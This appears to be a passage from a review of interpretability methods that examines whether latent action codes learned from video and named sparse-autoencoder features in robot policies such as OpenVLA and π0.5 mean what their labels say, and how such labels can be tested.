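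Segmentation is an alternative that needs no recorded actions. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) used an existing image model to outline the moving body and counted prediction errors only inside the outline. In the example, this would reduce the lorry's variance from 4 to 0. On the same kind of distracting videos, policies trained this way reached 36 per cent of the expert's score, compared with 8 per cent using the standard model and 57 per cent using a model trained with action labels.

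However, someone has to tell the image model which body to outline, and the method assumes that the demonstrator and the background occupy mostly separate parts of the picture. Dashboard footage doesn't fit this assumption, because the driver is out of frame and his braking changes the whole image.

Lee and colleagues compared three remedies on real robot videos. The first used action labels. The second used pairs of recordings showing the same movement in different settings, and trained the model to use the code from one to predict the next frame of the other. The third replaced raw pixels with the output of DINOv2, an image network that responds more to objects than to background detail. In the table, an error of 0 means a linear probe recovers the arm's change of position perfectly, and 1 means it does no better than guessing the average.

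| Training | Error in recovering the arm's movement | Frame the prediction resembled more in the swap test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.419 | Swapped frame, by 0.7 decibels |
| With action labels | 0.120 | True frame, by 4.0 decibels |
| With paired recordings | 0.359 | True frame, by 3.2 decibels |
| With DINOv2 | 0.315 | True frame, by 3.4 decibels |

All three remedies stopped the model from reproducing the swapped frame, but only labels made the arm's movement easy to recover. None of the models, including the one with labels, did better than guessing the average for the arm's rotation or the gripper. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small scale of the training. Even so, calling these codes "actions" would be misleading if a probe can't recover from them whether the robot was closing its hand.

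### Moving a code to another video

In 2026, several groups tested what information the codes contain by moving them between videos. They inferred a code from two frames of one video and gave it to the second network along with a frame from another. In *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026), a code inferred from a person's movement made a robot hand perform that movement in the generated video. Interpolating between the codes for two movements produced a single coherent movement that went part of the way, whereas blending the two videos' pixels produced two overlapping arms.

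Other groups report similar results. In *DexLatentWorld* (2026), averaging the codes for a forward and a rightward hand movement produced a path between the two. In *CLAW* (2026), a transplanted code made a robot's gripper follow the path from the source video, but the objects moved differently because they started in different places. *DreamX* (2026) turns a transplanted code into either video or robot commands, although its codes were shaped partly by real robot actions.

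A code that recorded only the background couldn't do any of this. Because the tests intervene on a trained model, they support the causal claim that changing the code changes the movement the model predicts. They are also compatible with the swap test, since a code can carry both movement and background. If only an arm moves in the source video, a transplant can't show what the code would have recorded if a lorry had been passing. A harder test would use a source video with a moving background and check whether the background in the new scene starts to move too.

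Most of these demonstrations also leave readers to judge the match by eye. *Action Transfer Across Character Body Plans in Latent-Action World Models* (2026) makes a stricter comparison using animated animals. The model predicts a bear's next frame using either the bear's own code, the code from a deer at the matching moment, or a code from another moment of the deer's movement. The paper compares each prediction with the bear's real next frame. The deer's other codes are an important control because almost any code might make the bear move plausibly.

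Even a precise match would show only that the code carries visible motion, which isn't the same as an action. In *LAPT-Scale*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) transplanted codes between three pairs of videos filmed from people's own viewpoints. The clearest changes were in how hands and objects moved relative to the camera. If a hand moves left in such a video, the person may have moved the hand left or turned their head to the right. A robot would need different motors to copy these two actions. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their codes may not correspond to movements that a robot can control separately.

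Their codes were still useful. Their robot succeeded in 55 per cent of trials on three tasks with no human video, and in 85 per cent with 5,000 hours of video labelled by the latent action model. There were only 20 trials per task, but this is a large gain, and training longer on robot data alone didn't produce it. However, codes that describe how hands and objects usually move might help a robot even if they don't identify what the person did.

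Accurate predictions of the next frame are also a poor guide to the quality of the codes. When Xiang and colleagues removed the part of the training that compares motion between frames, picture quality fell by only 0.1 decibels, but the robot's success rate on a simulated benchmark fell from 89.3 to 77.8 per cent.

*UniLAP* (Yao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checked codes against recorded robot actions by fitting a linear probe to the codes of a model trained on a large collection of human video. The codes accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in the actions in one collection of robot data and 19 per cent in another. In the second collection, a random summary of the current frame alone accounted for 10 per cent, so more than half of what the probe could read from the code was available without seeing any movement. A nonlinear probe might recover more, and these averages include rotation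 and the gripper, which Lee and colleagues' probes couldn't recover at all.

If a future model's code matched the driver's action exactly, we would learn from it that he braked, which is the behaviour we wanted to explain. To find his reason, we would have to look at what he saw and wanted. Similarly, to explain the behaviour of a robot trained on such codes, we would have to look inside its policy to find what in the scene leads it to select one code over another.

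## Do the features inside robot policies mean what their names say?

A robot's policy uses dozens of layers of arithmetic to turn a camera image and an instruction into a movement, such as reaching for a bowl. To explain the movement, researchers extract features from the numbers in one layer, name them, and change them to see what the robot does. Their claims are about the trained policy, not the people who controlled the robot arms in the demonstrations.

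Most of this work uses two policies, OpenVLA and π0.5. OpenVLA has seven billion parameters and outputs each movement as seven tokens, much as a language model outputs words. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, combines PaliGemma, a model of images and text, with a second network called the action expert, which produces the movements. Researchers usually test both policies on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

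### From a list of numbers to a name

A layer holds one list of numbers for each token, which can be a patch of the image, a word of the instruction or part of the coming movement. Call one such list x. In the sparse autoencoder that Ahmed and colleagues describe, an encoder turns x into feature strengths f, and a decoder rebuilds x from them:

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = c + f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + fₘuₘ

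Training sets W, b, c and the directions u. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and each u is a list as long as x, scaled here to length 1. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so most of them end up at zero.

Suppose that x has only two numbers, (2, 1), and that the learned directions include (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.894, 0.447). The first two together rebuild x with strengths 2 and 1. The third rebuilds x alone with a strength of 2.236. Neither option leaves a noticeable error, but the penalty is 3λ for the pair and 2.236λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. Researchers hope that a direction which lowers the penalty this much across millions of lists stands for something definite, such as a closing gripper, but the formula includes no term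 for what a direction stands for.

For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues used 16,384 features to rebuild lists of 4,096 numbers, with about 50 features active at a time. Instead of using the penalty, Swann and colleagues kept only the 100 strongest of 2,048 features at each moment in PaliGemma.

Swann and colleagues named features by hand. They compared a feature's strength over one episode with the camera images, then searched the data set for the episodes in which the feature was strongest. If it rose at the same kind of event in those episodes, they named it after that event. They could identify a consistent event or visual state for 95 of the 120 features in their random samples.

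Feature 128 in PaliGemma's layer 5, labelled "pre-grasp alignment", becomes more active as the gripper moves into position above an object. It activates again after the robot has put the object down if the arm returns to directly above it, so "gripper above an object" might be a better name.

To check a name, they steered the policy by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to every token:

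y′ = y + αv

Here y is the original activity, v is the feature's direction and α is the steering strength. In three tasks, steering with feature 128 made the robot approach the object and hover above it without picking it up. Steering with another feature, named for carrying an object to its goal, made the robot go straight to the goal without grasping the object. In one case, it shoved a basket out of the way.

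These results support a causal claim about the policy, and the behaviour is close to what one would expect from the features' names. But Swann and colleagues also report that many features with clean patterns had either little effect or an unpredictable one when steered.

### Memorised episodes or general skills?

To separate features that match particular training episodes from general ones, Swann and colleagues labelled 30 by hand, half of them general and half memorised, and fitted a formula to four statistics. For LIBERO it was

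P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89n + 1.80e + 0.52p − 0.36r)

where n is how many times the feature switches on in an episode, e is the share of episodes in which it appears, p is its average peak strength and r is how long it stays on, as a share of the episode. The function σ turns the total into a probability.

By this formula, 97.4 per cent of the PaliGemma features in the LIBERO version of π0.5 were memorised, as were 99.6 per cent of the features in OpenVLA. The share fell to 89.2 per cent when π0.5 was trained on DROID, a data set with 1,545 tasks. Swann and colleagues put more weight on this comparison than on the absolute numbers.

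The formula for classifying features as general or memorised is strict. Take a feature with a peak strength of 0.5 that stays on for a tenth of the episode. Its probability of being general is 83 per cent if it appears twice in every episode, but 43 per cent if it appears only once, so in the second case it counts as memorised even though it is present throughout the data. A feature for finishing the task would naturally appear once per episode. Swann and colleagues acknowledge such errors, including general features that fire too rarely to be recognised as general. They also left ambiguous features out of the 30 examples on which the formula scored perfectly, so that score is less impressive than it sounds.

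Ahmed and colleagues argue that the finding of widespread memorisation depends on how Swann and colleagues built the autoencoder and chose the names. Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of a frame into one list before fitting, which mixes the image, the instruction and the robot's state. They also never tested a name on episodes they hadn't inspected.

Independent evidence shows that averaging can destroy information the policy needs. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced the activity of π0.5's action expert with an autoencoder's reconstruction. The policy normally succeeded in 89.9 per cent of episodes. With the reconstruction, it succeeded in 81.3 per cent when the autoencoder processed each token separately and 3.3 per cent when it processed an average across tokens. In PaliGemma, the averaged version reduced success to zero at every layer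 up to layer 12, including the one where Swann and colleagues found feature 128. This test is harsher than anything Swann and colleagues did, because it writes the same average back to every position, but it makes the objection plausible.

Ahmed and colleagues fitted their autoencoder to each token separately. Before looking at any features, they listed possible names, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They used the simulator's records to determine when each name was true. A feature gets a name if the name is true at least 90 per cent of the times the feature fires, and the feature fires at least 5 per cent of the times the name is true. The name must then meet the same standard on other episodes. For OpenVLA, these included new starting states and a task not used in fitting or naming.

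Some names passed, but none did when the researchers applied the same rule to individual neurons, random directions or an untrained copy of the policy. Two runs with different random starts shared 81 to 83 per cent of the named features, much more than the 30 per cent overlap that Paulo and Belrose found among all features in a language model.

The 5 per cent requirement is lenient, however. If the gripper is about to close in 1,000 frames, a feature can be named "gripper closing next" even if it fires in only 50 of them and in five frames where the gripper is not about to close. The name is nearly always right when the feature is on, but we learn almost nothing about whether the gripper is about to close when the feature is off.

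The results also don't show that memorised features are rare. In OpenVLA, between 28 and 59 of each autoencoder's 16,384 features kept their names on new starting states, which is at most 0.4 per cent. Swann and colleagues had classified about the same share of OpenVLA's features as general. An unnamed feature need not be memorised, because it might stand for something that wasn't on the list. But the unnamed features weren't sorted into general and memorised ones, so it is still unclear how many of the other features are memorised. Ahmed and colleagues did show that a feature can keep its name on a new task, which Swann and colleagues hadn't tested.

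### The missing tenth of a per cent

Even a complete set of correct names would cover only the part of the policy's activity that the autoencoder captures. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested how much the rest matters by replacing the original activity with the autoencoder's output. At OpenVLA's layer 16, the autoencoder reproduced 99.9 per cent of the variance, but success on LIBERO fell from 68 per cent to zero.

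OpenVLA is sensitive to such small errors because it chooses each of its seven action tokens from 256 possible values. A slight error can change which value it chooses, and each token affects the next. The failed robots typically ended up barely moving, and because the camera image then stayed the same, they remained stuck.

The same replacement did almost no harm to π0.5, which outputs continuous movements. It still succeeded in at least 95 per cent of episodes, whichever layer was tested. Grant and colleagues found a similar pattern in OpenVLA. Replacing the activity reduced the original model's success to zero at every layer except the last, but had little effect on a version retrained to output continuous movements.

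Explained variance weights an error the same wherever it occurs in the policy's activity, but the policy relies on some of that activity more than the rest. A decision may depend on the small part that the features leave out, and then no feature's name could explain it. Ahmed and colleagues' features for one set of OpenVLA tasks left about a fifth of the variance unexplained. Steering avoids part of this problem, because adding a direction leaves the rest of the activity in place.

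One remedy is to weight each reconstruction error by how much it would change the predicted action, as *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) does. This weighting made the reconstructed activity less accurate but preserved the policy's actions better.

### Turning a feature up or down

Ahmed and colleagues ran the most systematic steering test. They clamped one feature at a time to 1.5 times its highest recorded strength while OpenVLA attempted the unseen task, and measured the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, that share rose from 0.00–0.25 to 0.92–1.00. Clamping other features, or adding a random vector of the same size, barely changed it.

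| Named movement and task set | No clamp | One feature | Other features | All features with that name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards +x, Spatial | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Towards −x, Spatial | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Up, Object | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Down, Spatial | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Down, Object | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

This strongly supports the causal claim about the policy. In the −x row, though, one feature named for that movement produced it almost every time, but pushing along the combined direction of all the features with that name hardly did. Some of the others must have had a different effect, although they were all named by the same rule. Ahmed and colleagues also clamped the best available feature for a concept even when no name for that concept had held up on new episodes, so not all 12 successes are evidence for the naming rule.

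The names also matched π0.5's movements, but steering had the opposite effect. Clamping the feature named for +x reduced movement that way from 36 per cent of steps to 6 per cent. Another feature was labelled −x, but the label was right at most 37 per cent of the time, too rarely to count as a name. Clamping that feature raised movement towards +x to 100 per cent of steps and stopped the robot from completing the task.

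Ahmed and colleagues say the reversal isn't an error in the name, because directions fitted to the correct labels were also reversed. The name correctly describes when the feature is on, but an engineer who read "move towards +x" as the reason for a movement would have the causal relation backwards.

The named features were also more useful for detecting failures than for explaining them. A monitor based on them caught 99 per cent of π0.5's failures in simulation, with false alarms in 3 per cent of successful episodes. When a language model diagnosed failures from the record of named features, it identified the right type only a third of the time. For OpenVLA, it was right in 15 of 48 cases. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to their list of concepts, which leaves out some of the task stages needed to tell one failure from another.

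Jin and colleagues instead chose features by starting from events in the robot's behaviour. They simplified each path of the gripper to a few points joined by straight lines, grouped the points that recurred across episodes of a task, and ranked features by how sharply each one changed around those points. In OpenVLA's layer 31, setting a top-ranked feature to zero reduced success by 19.2 percentage points on average, while setting a random active feature to zero made no difference.

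The ranking finds features that matter to OpenVLA, but it doesn't show what they mean. When the researchers chose a feature for an event in one task and suppressed it in another, success fell by 17.3 points, almost as much as the 17.8 points on the original task, so a name taken from the original event would be too narrow. Jin and colleagues suggest that many of these features are involved in movements common to several tasks, such as reaching and grasping, but say the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

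In π0.5, amplifying one top-ranked feature made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 centimetres higher, and it still completed the task every time. In another task, amplifying a randomly chosen feature raised the lift by 6.1 centimetres. Either feature could easily have been named "lift". In a later experiment, the researchers gave the robot an unrelated instruction, and amplifying a third feature no longer raised the bowl. That feature seems to adjust a lift that is already going to happen, which is less than its name suggests.

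Researchers can also steer a policy without an autoencoder. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found directions in OpenVLA and π0, a predecessor of π0.5, by matching internal activity to words for things like speed. They used these directions to change the robot's behaviour in simulation and on a real arm. Jin and colleagues tried the method on π0.5, using words for red and yellow while an arm was told to approach coloured chips. The directions didn't consistently send the arm towards the right colour, and the results overlapped with those from random directions.

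Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues report in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* that simple linear methods recover action-related features accurately from π0.5 but poorly from OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues, however, found that directions fitted by regression moved OpenVLA's arm the way their names indicated in at least 95 per cent of steps. How easily a policy can be read may depend on the layer and the kind of feature.

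### The bowl, or the place where the bowl used to be?

Grant and colleagues raise an objection that researchers can't resolve by steering a single feature. Suppose the bowl is 30 centimetres to the left of the robot in every demonstration. A feature that is strong whenever the robot reaches for the bowl is then also strong whenever it reaches for that spot. If a researcher strengthens the feature and the arm goes to the bowl, the result fits the names "bowl" and "30 centimetres to the left" equally well.

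The two names would give very different explanations. The person controlling the arm reached to the left because the bowl was there, and would have reached elsewhere if it had moved. A policy can copy those movements perfectly by learning to reach for that spot, which would be causal confusion. In an example from Grant and colleagues, π0.5 puts a tin of soup into a basket as demonstrated, but drops it on the floor when someone moves the basket five centimetres.

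To separate the two readings, they replaced the activity wholesale instead of steering one feature. They recorded the activity in π0.5's action expert during a successful task A. Then they ran the policy on task B, with a different scene and instruction, and overwrote the expert's activity at each step with the recording:

H(B, t) ← H(A, t)

If the activity meant "go to the object", the policy should use the new scene to find its target, but if it meant "go to this place", the arm should repeat its old path. The arm moved as it had in task A in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, and completed task B in only 2.6 per cent. Random activity of the same size also made the task fail, but didn't make the arm repeat the old path more often than chance.

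The 99.6 per cent figure comes from comparing the direction of movement step by step. When Grant and colleagues compared whole paths, 87 per cent of a smaller set of episodes were closer to task A. For long tasks the share was 46 per cent, which they attribute to runs that ended early.

They repeated the experiment with a real arm. When they used activity recorded while the arm put a soft toy in a bowl or stacked blocks, it performed the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 runs, the gripper repeated the recorded movement and released at the recorded position, even if it had picked up the wrong block or nothing at all.

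These results are weaker evidence about ordinary behaviour than they seem. Grant and colleagues overwrote layers 16 and 17, the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, which left almost no later step at which the new scene could change the movement. Even an expert that had found the bowl by sight in task A would by this stage have encoded a movement towards a particular place, and replaying that activity would send the arm there whatever was on the table. The experiment shows that the late activity encodes a path, but not how the policy chose it.

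Without the injected recording, the policy on the real arm went to the displaced object, so in that setting, at least, it wasn't just returning to a remembered spot.

Ordinary runs in simulation provide better evidence that the policies depend on position. Grant and colleagues cite tests by Zhou and colleagues in which slightly displacing objects reduced OpenVLA's success to zero and π0.5's to 38 per cent at most. They also found that the instruction often has little effect on π0.5 when the scene suggests what to do. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Yet a simple classifier could identify the kind of instruction from the policy's late layers with over 99 per cent accuracy. A feature named after the instruction could therefore track it accurately but have little influence on what the robot did.

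### Can tests on new positions answer the objection?

Some of Ahmed and colleagues' results avoid this problem. "Up" and "towards +x" name directions, not objects, so these labels don't depend on where the bowl stood in training. The clamps also worked on a task that wasn't in the autoencoder's training data, which would be unlikely if each feature were tied to one memorized path.

Names such as "bowl grasped" are more open to doubt. New starting states help test them only if the objects move far enough to distinguish their new places from their old ones. For π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues moved every movable object by up to 12 or 13 centimetres and turned it by up to 45 degrees, which made 30 per cent of the attempts fail. Between 42 and 53 names per task still held on layouts not used to choose them. The feature named for the basket was right 92 per cent of the time about which image patches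 contained the basket, compared with 9 per cent for guessing from a patch's position.

That feature follows the basket rather than a fixed part of the picture, so the objection doesn't refute the pattern claim. The causal claim is still untested, because Ahmed and colleagues clamped only features for movements. A policy could represent the basket's position correctly and still move the arm to where the basket used to be.

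*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* comes closest to a direct test. Its features are made of three numbers instead of one, so a single feature can represent something like a position in space. It compares these with the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The researchers told a robot to pick up one object and put it in a basket, then changed a few features on the word for that object to try to make the robot reach for a different object. They placed the objects and the basket at random in every trial.

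The robot went for the new object in all 60 trials and completed the task with it in 93.3 per cent of them. With the ordinary autoencoder, the figures were 88.3 and 75 per cent. The robot can't have been relying on a remembered location, because the location wasn't fixed. In this policy, the features on the word determine which object the robot looks for, and the robot finds it by sight.

The same study found that an edit's effect depends on where in the policy it is made. Changing the word in an early layer changed which object the robot was looking for. Changing image patches in a middle layer changed where the robot perceived each object to be. In a late layer, changing a single feature on the token from which the policy reads its action shifted the position the robot aimed for. The researchers measured the last two effects only from the robot's first predicted movements, not over whole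 episodes.

This suggests that a policy may represent the object early on and convert it into a position later, which would reconcile the findings. Grant and colleagues would then find a position at the end of the action expert even if the policy had recognised the object. Their own results also support this. They replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler, then added a single direction at layer 2 of PaliGemma. The policy completed the intended task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 with the filler alone and 6 with a random direction. They conclude that the language-and-vision part selects the goal and the action expert holds the coordinates. But they computed the direction from runs in the same scene, so this test can't show whether the direction represents the object or its position.

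### A name that holds in one policy may fail in another

Grant and colleagues also injected recorded activity into four other policies. With all four, the robot nearly always failed the new task, but how often it repeated the old movements varied greatly. The main figures leave out near-ties, where the movement was about equally similar to both tasks, and for some policies counting them changes the rate of repetition a lot.

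| Policy | Old task dominates, near-ties left out | Near-ties included |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (continuous movements) | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The 6.7 per cent for GR00T N1.5 is based on the gripper's velocity rather than the commanded action, so it isn't strictly comparable. Still, only π0.5 repeats the old movements almost always by both measures. It is also the only policy that Grant and colleagues tested on a real arm, so the claim that these policies store paths as coordinates rests mostly on π0.5.

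In SmolVLA, the result depended on which part of the policy was overwritten. Injecting activity into the action expert made the old task dominate in 78.6 per cent of episodes and sent the arm to the wrong place. When the activity was injected into the language-and-vision part, the old task dominated in only 25.6 per cent of episodes, and the arm tended to stall.

Single features differ in the same way. When Jin and colleagues set top-ranked features in π0.5's action expert to zero, success fell from 96 per cent to nearly zero, almost regardless of how they had ranked the features. Doing the same in its PaliGemma backbone lowered success by at most three percentage points. A correctly named backbone feature could still look irrelevant in this test, perhaps because other features carry the same information. A feature in the action expert can look essential because removing it destabilises the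 whole arm, which is little evidence of whether its name is correct.

### Tracing a feature back to the demonstrations

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* also tested whether a feature's name was accurate by changing what the policy learned from. One feature in π0.5 is active when the robot tries again after a failed grasp. The researchers found the parts of DROID's demonstrations where this feature was strong and retrained the policy so that it did not learn from the actions in those parts, about 1.4 per cent of the training tokens. Then they closed the robot's gripper by hand before it could grasp anything and timed how long the robot took to reopen it.

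The delay rose from 3.1 seconds to 12.9 in the paper's results table, though the text gives 1.9 and 14.3. Removing the same amount of data at random raised the delay only to 4.3 seconds. On ordinary runs, the retrained policy completed every task. The demonstrations selected using the feature were therefore the ones that taught the policy to reopen its gripper. The feature's strongest examples alone could not have shown this.

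The name "failure recovery" may still overstate what the feature represents. In the test, a researcher had closed the gripper, so no grasp had failed. "Gripper closed with nothing in it" would fit the results just as well. The demonstrators presumably reopened the gripper because they saw they had missed, but the policy has no memory of earlier frames, so it can respond only to the current one.

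## How should a label be tested before it is used as an explanation?

A researcher can close a robot's gripper by hand to see what one of its features responds to, but can't change the traffic a driver met in Karlsruhe years ago. Researchers can still check a label like "slower car ahead" in other ways, some of which need no new recordings.

Researchers have often skipped these checks. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 published claims about game-playing programs, all based on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a program's output. Forty of them offered an explanation of what the program was doing, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test. One, for example, was that a program had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation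 that would show the program had not made this mistake.

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in a fixed form before testing it: certain objects are salient, so the program has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. This makes each part of the claim falsifiable.

It makes sense to check first whether the fitting method could have found the right feature at all, then to test the pattern claim, followed by the predictive, causal and reason claims.

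### Trying the method on drivers whose reasons are known

In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) advise psychologists to test a method on simulated data before trusting it on real data. In one such test, called parameter recovery, psychologists simulate the choices of a person with known settings, such as learning speed, then fit the model to those choices and compare the fitted settings with the true ones.

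Model recovery is a similar check on whether the method can distinguish rival explanations. Wilson and Collins simulated five models of someone choosing between two slot machines, fitted all five to each set of choices, and recorded which one fitted best. When the choices came from the random model, that model always fitted best. However, when the random model fitted best, there was only a 54 per cent chance that it had produced the choices, because noisy versions of the other models often produced random-looking choices too. The most complex model fitted best on only 30 per cent of the data sets it had produced, but when it did fit best, there was a 97 per cent chance that it had produced the choices. Someone with real data knows which model fitted best, so they need to know how likely that model is to be correct.

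These checks are still in use. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* (2025) simulated 200 data sets and found correlations of 0.948 and 0.996 between the true and recovered values of its best model's two settings. Its model comparison also identified the correct model with near certainty.

Wilson and Collins warn that even perfect recovery is a best case, because the process in a real person's head is probably much more complicated than the model. Hahn and Zoubir tested their driving model only on artificial data that closely matched its assumptions. Artificial drivers that the model can't match would be more informative. One might brake according to the time it would take to reach the car ahead, which the model can't represent as a single feature. Another might keep braking for a second after the danger had passed. The researchers would know why each driver braked, so they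 could see which false reasons the pictures suggested.

Leaving something out of a model can also distort the parts that remain. Wilson and Collins simulated learners who slightly preferred the slot machine on the left. When the fitted model had no term for this preference, it recovered the learners' other settings much less accurately. Adding the term largely fixed the problem, even though nobody was interested in the preference itself. Hahn and Zoubir's model has no term for what the driver was doing a moment earlier. If drivers tend to keep doing what they are doing, the model has to attribute that tendency to something on the road.

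A label can also be tested on real people who follow known rules. In *Using Causal Analysis to Learn Specifications from Task Demonstrations* (Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy, 2019), people guided a robot arm holding a pepper shaker across a table. The researchers assigned each person a type. Careful users kept away from every object, normal users avoided only cups, and aggressive users took the shortest path. The trained model identified the correct type in 99 per cent of cases. This is better evidence for a label than a plausible picture, because the researchers knew what each person was trying to avoid. But they had also told the model which examples belonged to which type, so the result doesn't show whether the model would have found the distinction by itself.

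Refitting the model to the same recording is an easier check. Fitting procedures can get stuck on an answer that is better than similar answers but not the best overall, so Wilson and Collins recommend starting from many random points and keeping the best result. Anyone interpreting the features should also compare the results. Hahn and Zoubir acknowledge that with very noisy data their procedure finds several almost equally probable explanations, yet they interpreted only the most probable one. They could count how many of the others contain a similar feature, then repeat the fit with different priors and a different weight on the actions. If the feature disappears under a reasonable alternative, there is little point in debating its label. Even a feature that keeps appearing may be a mistake, like the dashboard brake light.

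### Scoring a label on fresh cases

A label can describe a feature's strongest examples well but its other examples badly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens. Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to write and score labels for 300,000 neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues took 300 labels at random from the best-scoring 0.6 per cent and tested them on new sentences.

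When a sentence contained something the label covered, the neuron fired 64 per cent of the time. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". When the neuron fired, the label covered its trigger only half the time. GPT-4's original scores did not predict accuracy on the new sentences. Among the 300 labels, the correlation between the two was −0.1.

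The scores were misleading because each was based on only ten pieces of text, five that made the neuron fire strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The five strong examples all contain "2000", so they fit the label. The error would show up only if one of the random texts contained "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent. The remedy is to search deliberately for texts that contain "2001".

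Since then, many researchers have moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders, and some use stricter rules. Ahmed and colleagues require a robot feature's name to be true at least 90 per cent of the time when the feature fires, compared with 50 per cent for the neurons. But they require the feature to fire at least 5 per cent of the time when the name is true, compared with 64 per cent for the neurons. (The two papers swap the meanings of "precision" and "recall", so the figures can't be compared by name.) So many misses may be acceptable in a failure alarm that draws on many features, but they make a single feature a poor basis for explaining why a robot closed its gripper.

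Nobody can count a label's errors without knowing what the label covers. Huang and colleagues give the example "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai". It is unclear whether this label predicts that the neuron fires on Paris. More than 30 per cent of the labels contained the phrase "related to". They suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English. In a driving label, "close" could become "less than one second behind", which a computer can check in every frame.

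### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Even a label that passes on fresh cases may not describe anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights and reported that the features scored about as well as those from trained models (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

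Labels for a random network's features might still describe the input text accurately. Such a network passes on a scrambled version of its input, so one of its features can respond to the word "Thursday" even though the network has learned nothing about the days of the week. The label is a mistake only when someone presents it as a discovery about the network.

This reply seems right, but accepting it means accepting the important point that a high score doesn't show that training produced the feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises the same doubt about the autoencoders themselves, because those with parts frozen, or nearly frozen, at random values still got high interpretability scores.

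The control is more encouraging for robots, since Ahmed and colleagues' rule named nothing in an untrained copy of OpenVLA. In two other policies, though, the rule gave movement names to some individual numbers in the part that produces movements, without using an autoencoder. Those numbers already follow the robot's motion, so the autoencoder added little for these names.

A similar control for the driving model would be to shift the record of the driver's actions by ten seconds, so that each scan is paired with something he did at another time, and then refit the model. The features would still show cars, because the scans do. The researchers could mix pictures of these features with pictures of the real ones and ask colleagues to explain each picture without knowing which set it came from. If the colleagues explained both sets equally convincingly, a convincing explanation would not be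 evidence that a feature was related to the driver's actions.

### Good forecasts from an empty model

The obvious way to test the predictive claim is to predict what the driver does on entire new drives and compare the predictions with those of simple rules. The most important rule is that he will keep doing what he was doing a moment ago, a prediction that needs no information about the road.

Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, compare rules that predict a repeat of the last action to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's. The forecast is right more often than chance but doesn't explain how weather works. A fairer test of a driving feature would use only the moments when the driver changes what he is doing, because that kind of rule always fails there.

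The simple rule that a label should be tested against depends on the task. Ahmed and colleagues compared their failure alarm, which was based on named features, with a timer that went off whenever an attempt lasted longer than 95 per cent of successful ones. The timer went off 49 to 158 steps after things started to go wrong. The alarm went off after 10 to 28 steps, so the features reflected more than elapsed time.

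A model can predict a person's choices well by staying close to their past choices, because it is given those at every step. Better baselines don't remove this weakness. Palminteri and colleagues recommend also running the model by itself, with its own earlier choices as its history, and checking whether it behaves like the person.

A model can predict a learner's choices better than a rival model and still fail to reproduce the learner's behaviour. In one demonstration, an artificial learner chose between two symbols. One paid off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the two swapped after 15 choices. Two simple models were fitted to the learner's choices. One repeated the last choice with a fixed probability, and the other tended to stay after a reward and switch after a failure. The repeating model predicted the choices better, even though it ignored rewards. But when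 the models generated their own choices, the repeating model couldn't follow the swap at all.

Palminteri and colleagues conclude that a model which can't reproduce an important effect should be rejected, however well it predicts. Their second example suggests some caution. They fitted the same kind of data with a standard learning model, which updates the value of each symbol after every reward. It reproduced the response to the swap, but not the way successive choices depended on each other. The data came from this same model with some noise added to its values, so rejecting it outright would have thrown away an almost correct explanation. A failed simulation shows that the model is missing something, but finding out what takes more work.

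Simulation can also expose a model that learns a task better than the learner it was fitted to. Wilson and Collins describe a task with three pictures, in which the correct response depends on the picture. They simulated one learner that could see the pictures and another that couldn't, then fitted a model that assumes the pictures are visible to each learner's choices. The model predicted the blind learner's choices better, because that learner was more consistent. But when they simulated the model as fitted to the blind learner, it learned the task much better than the blind learner had.

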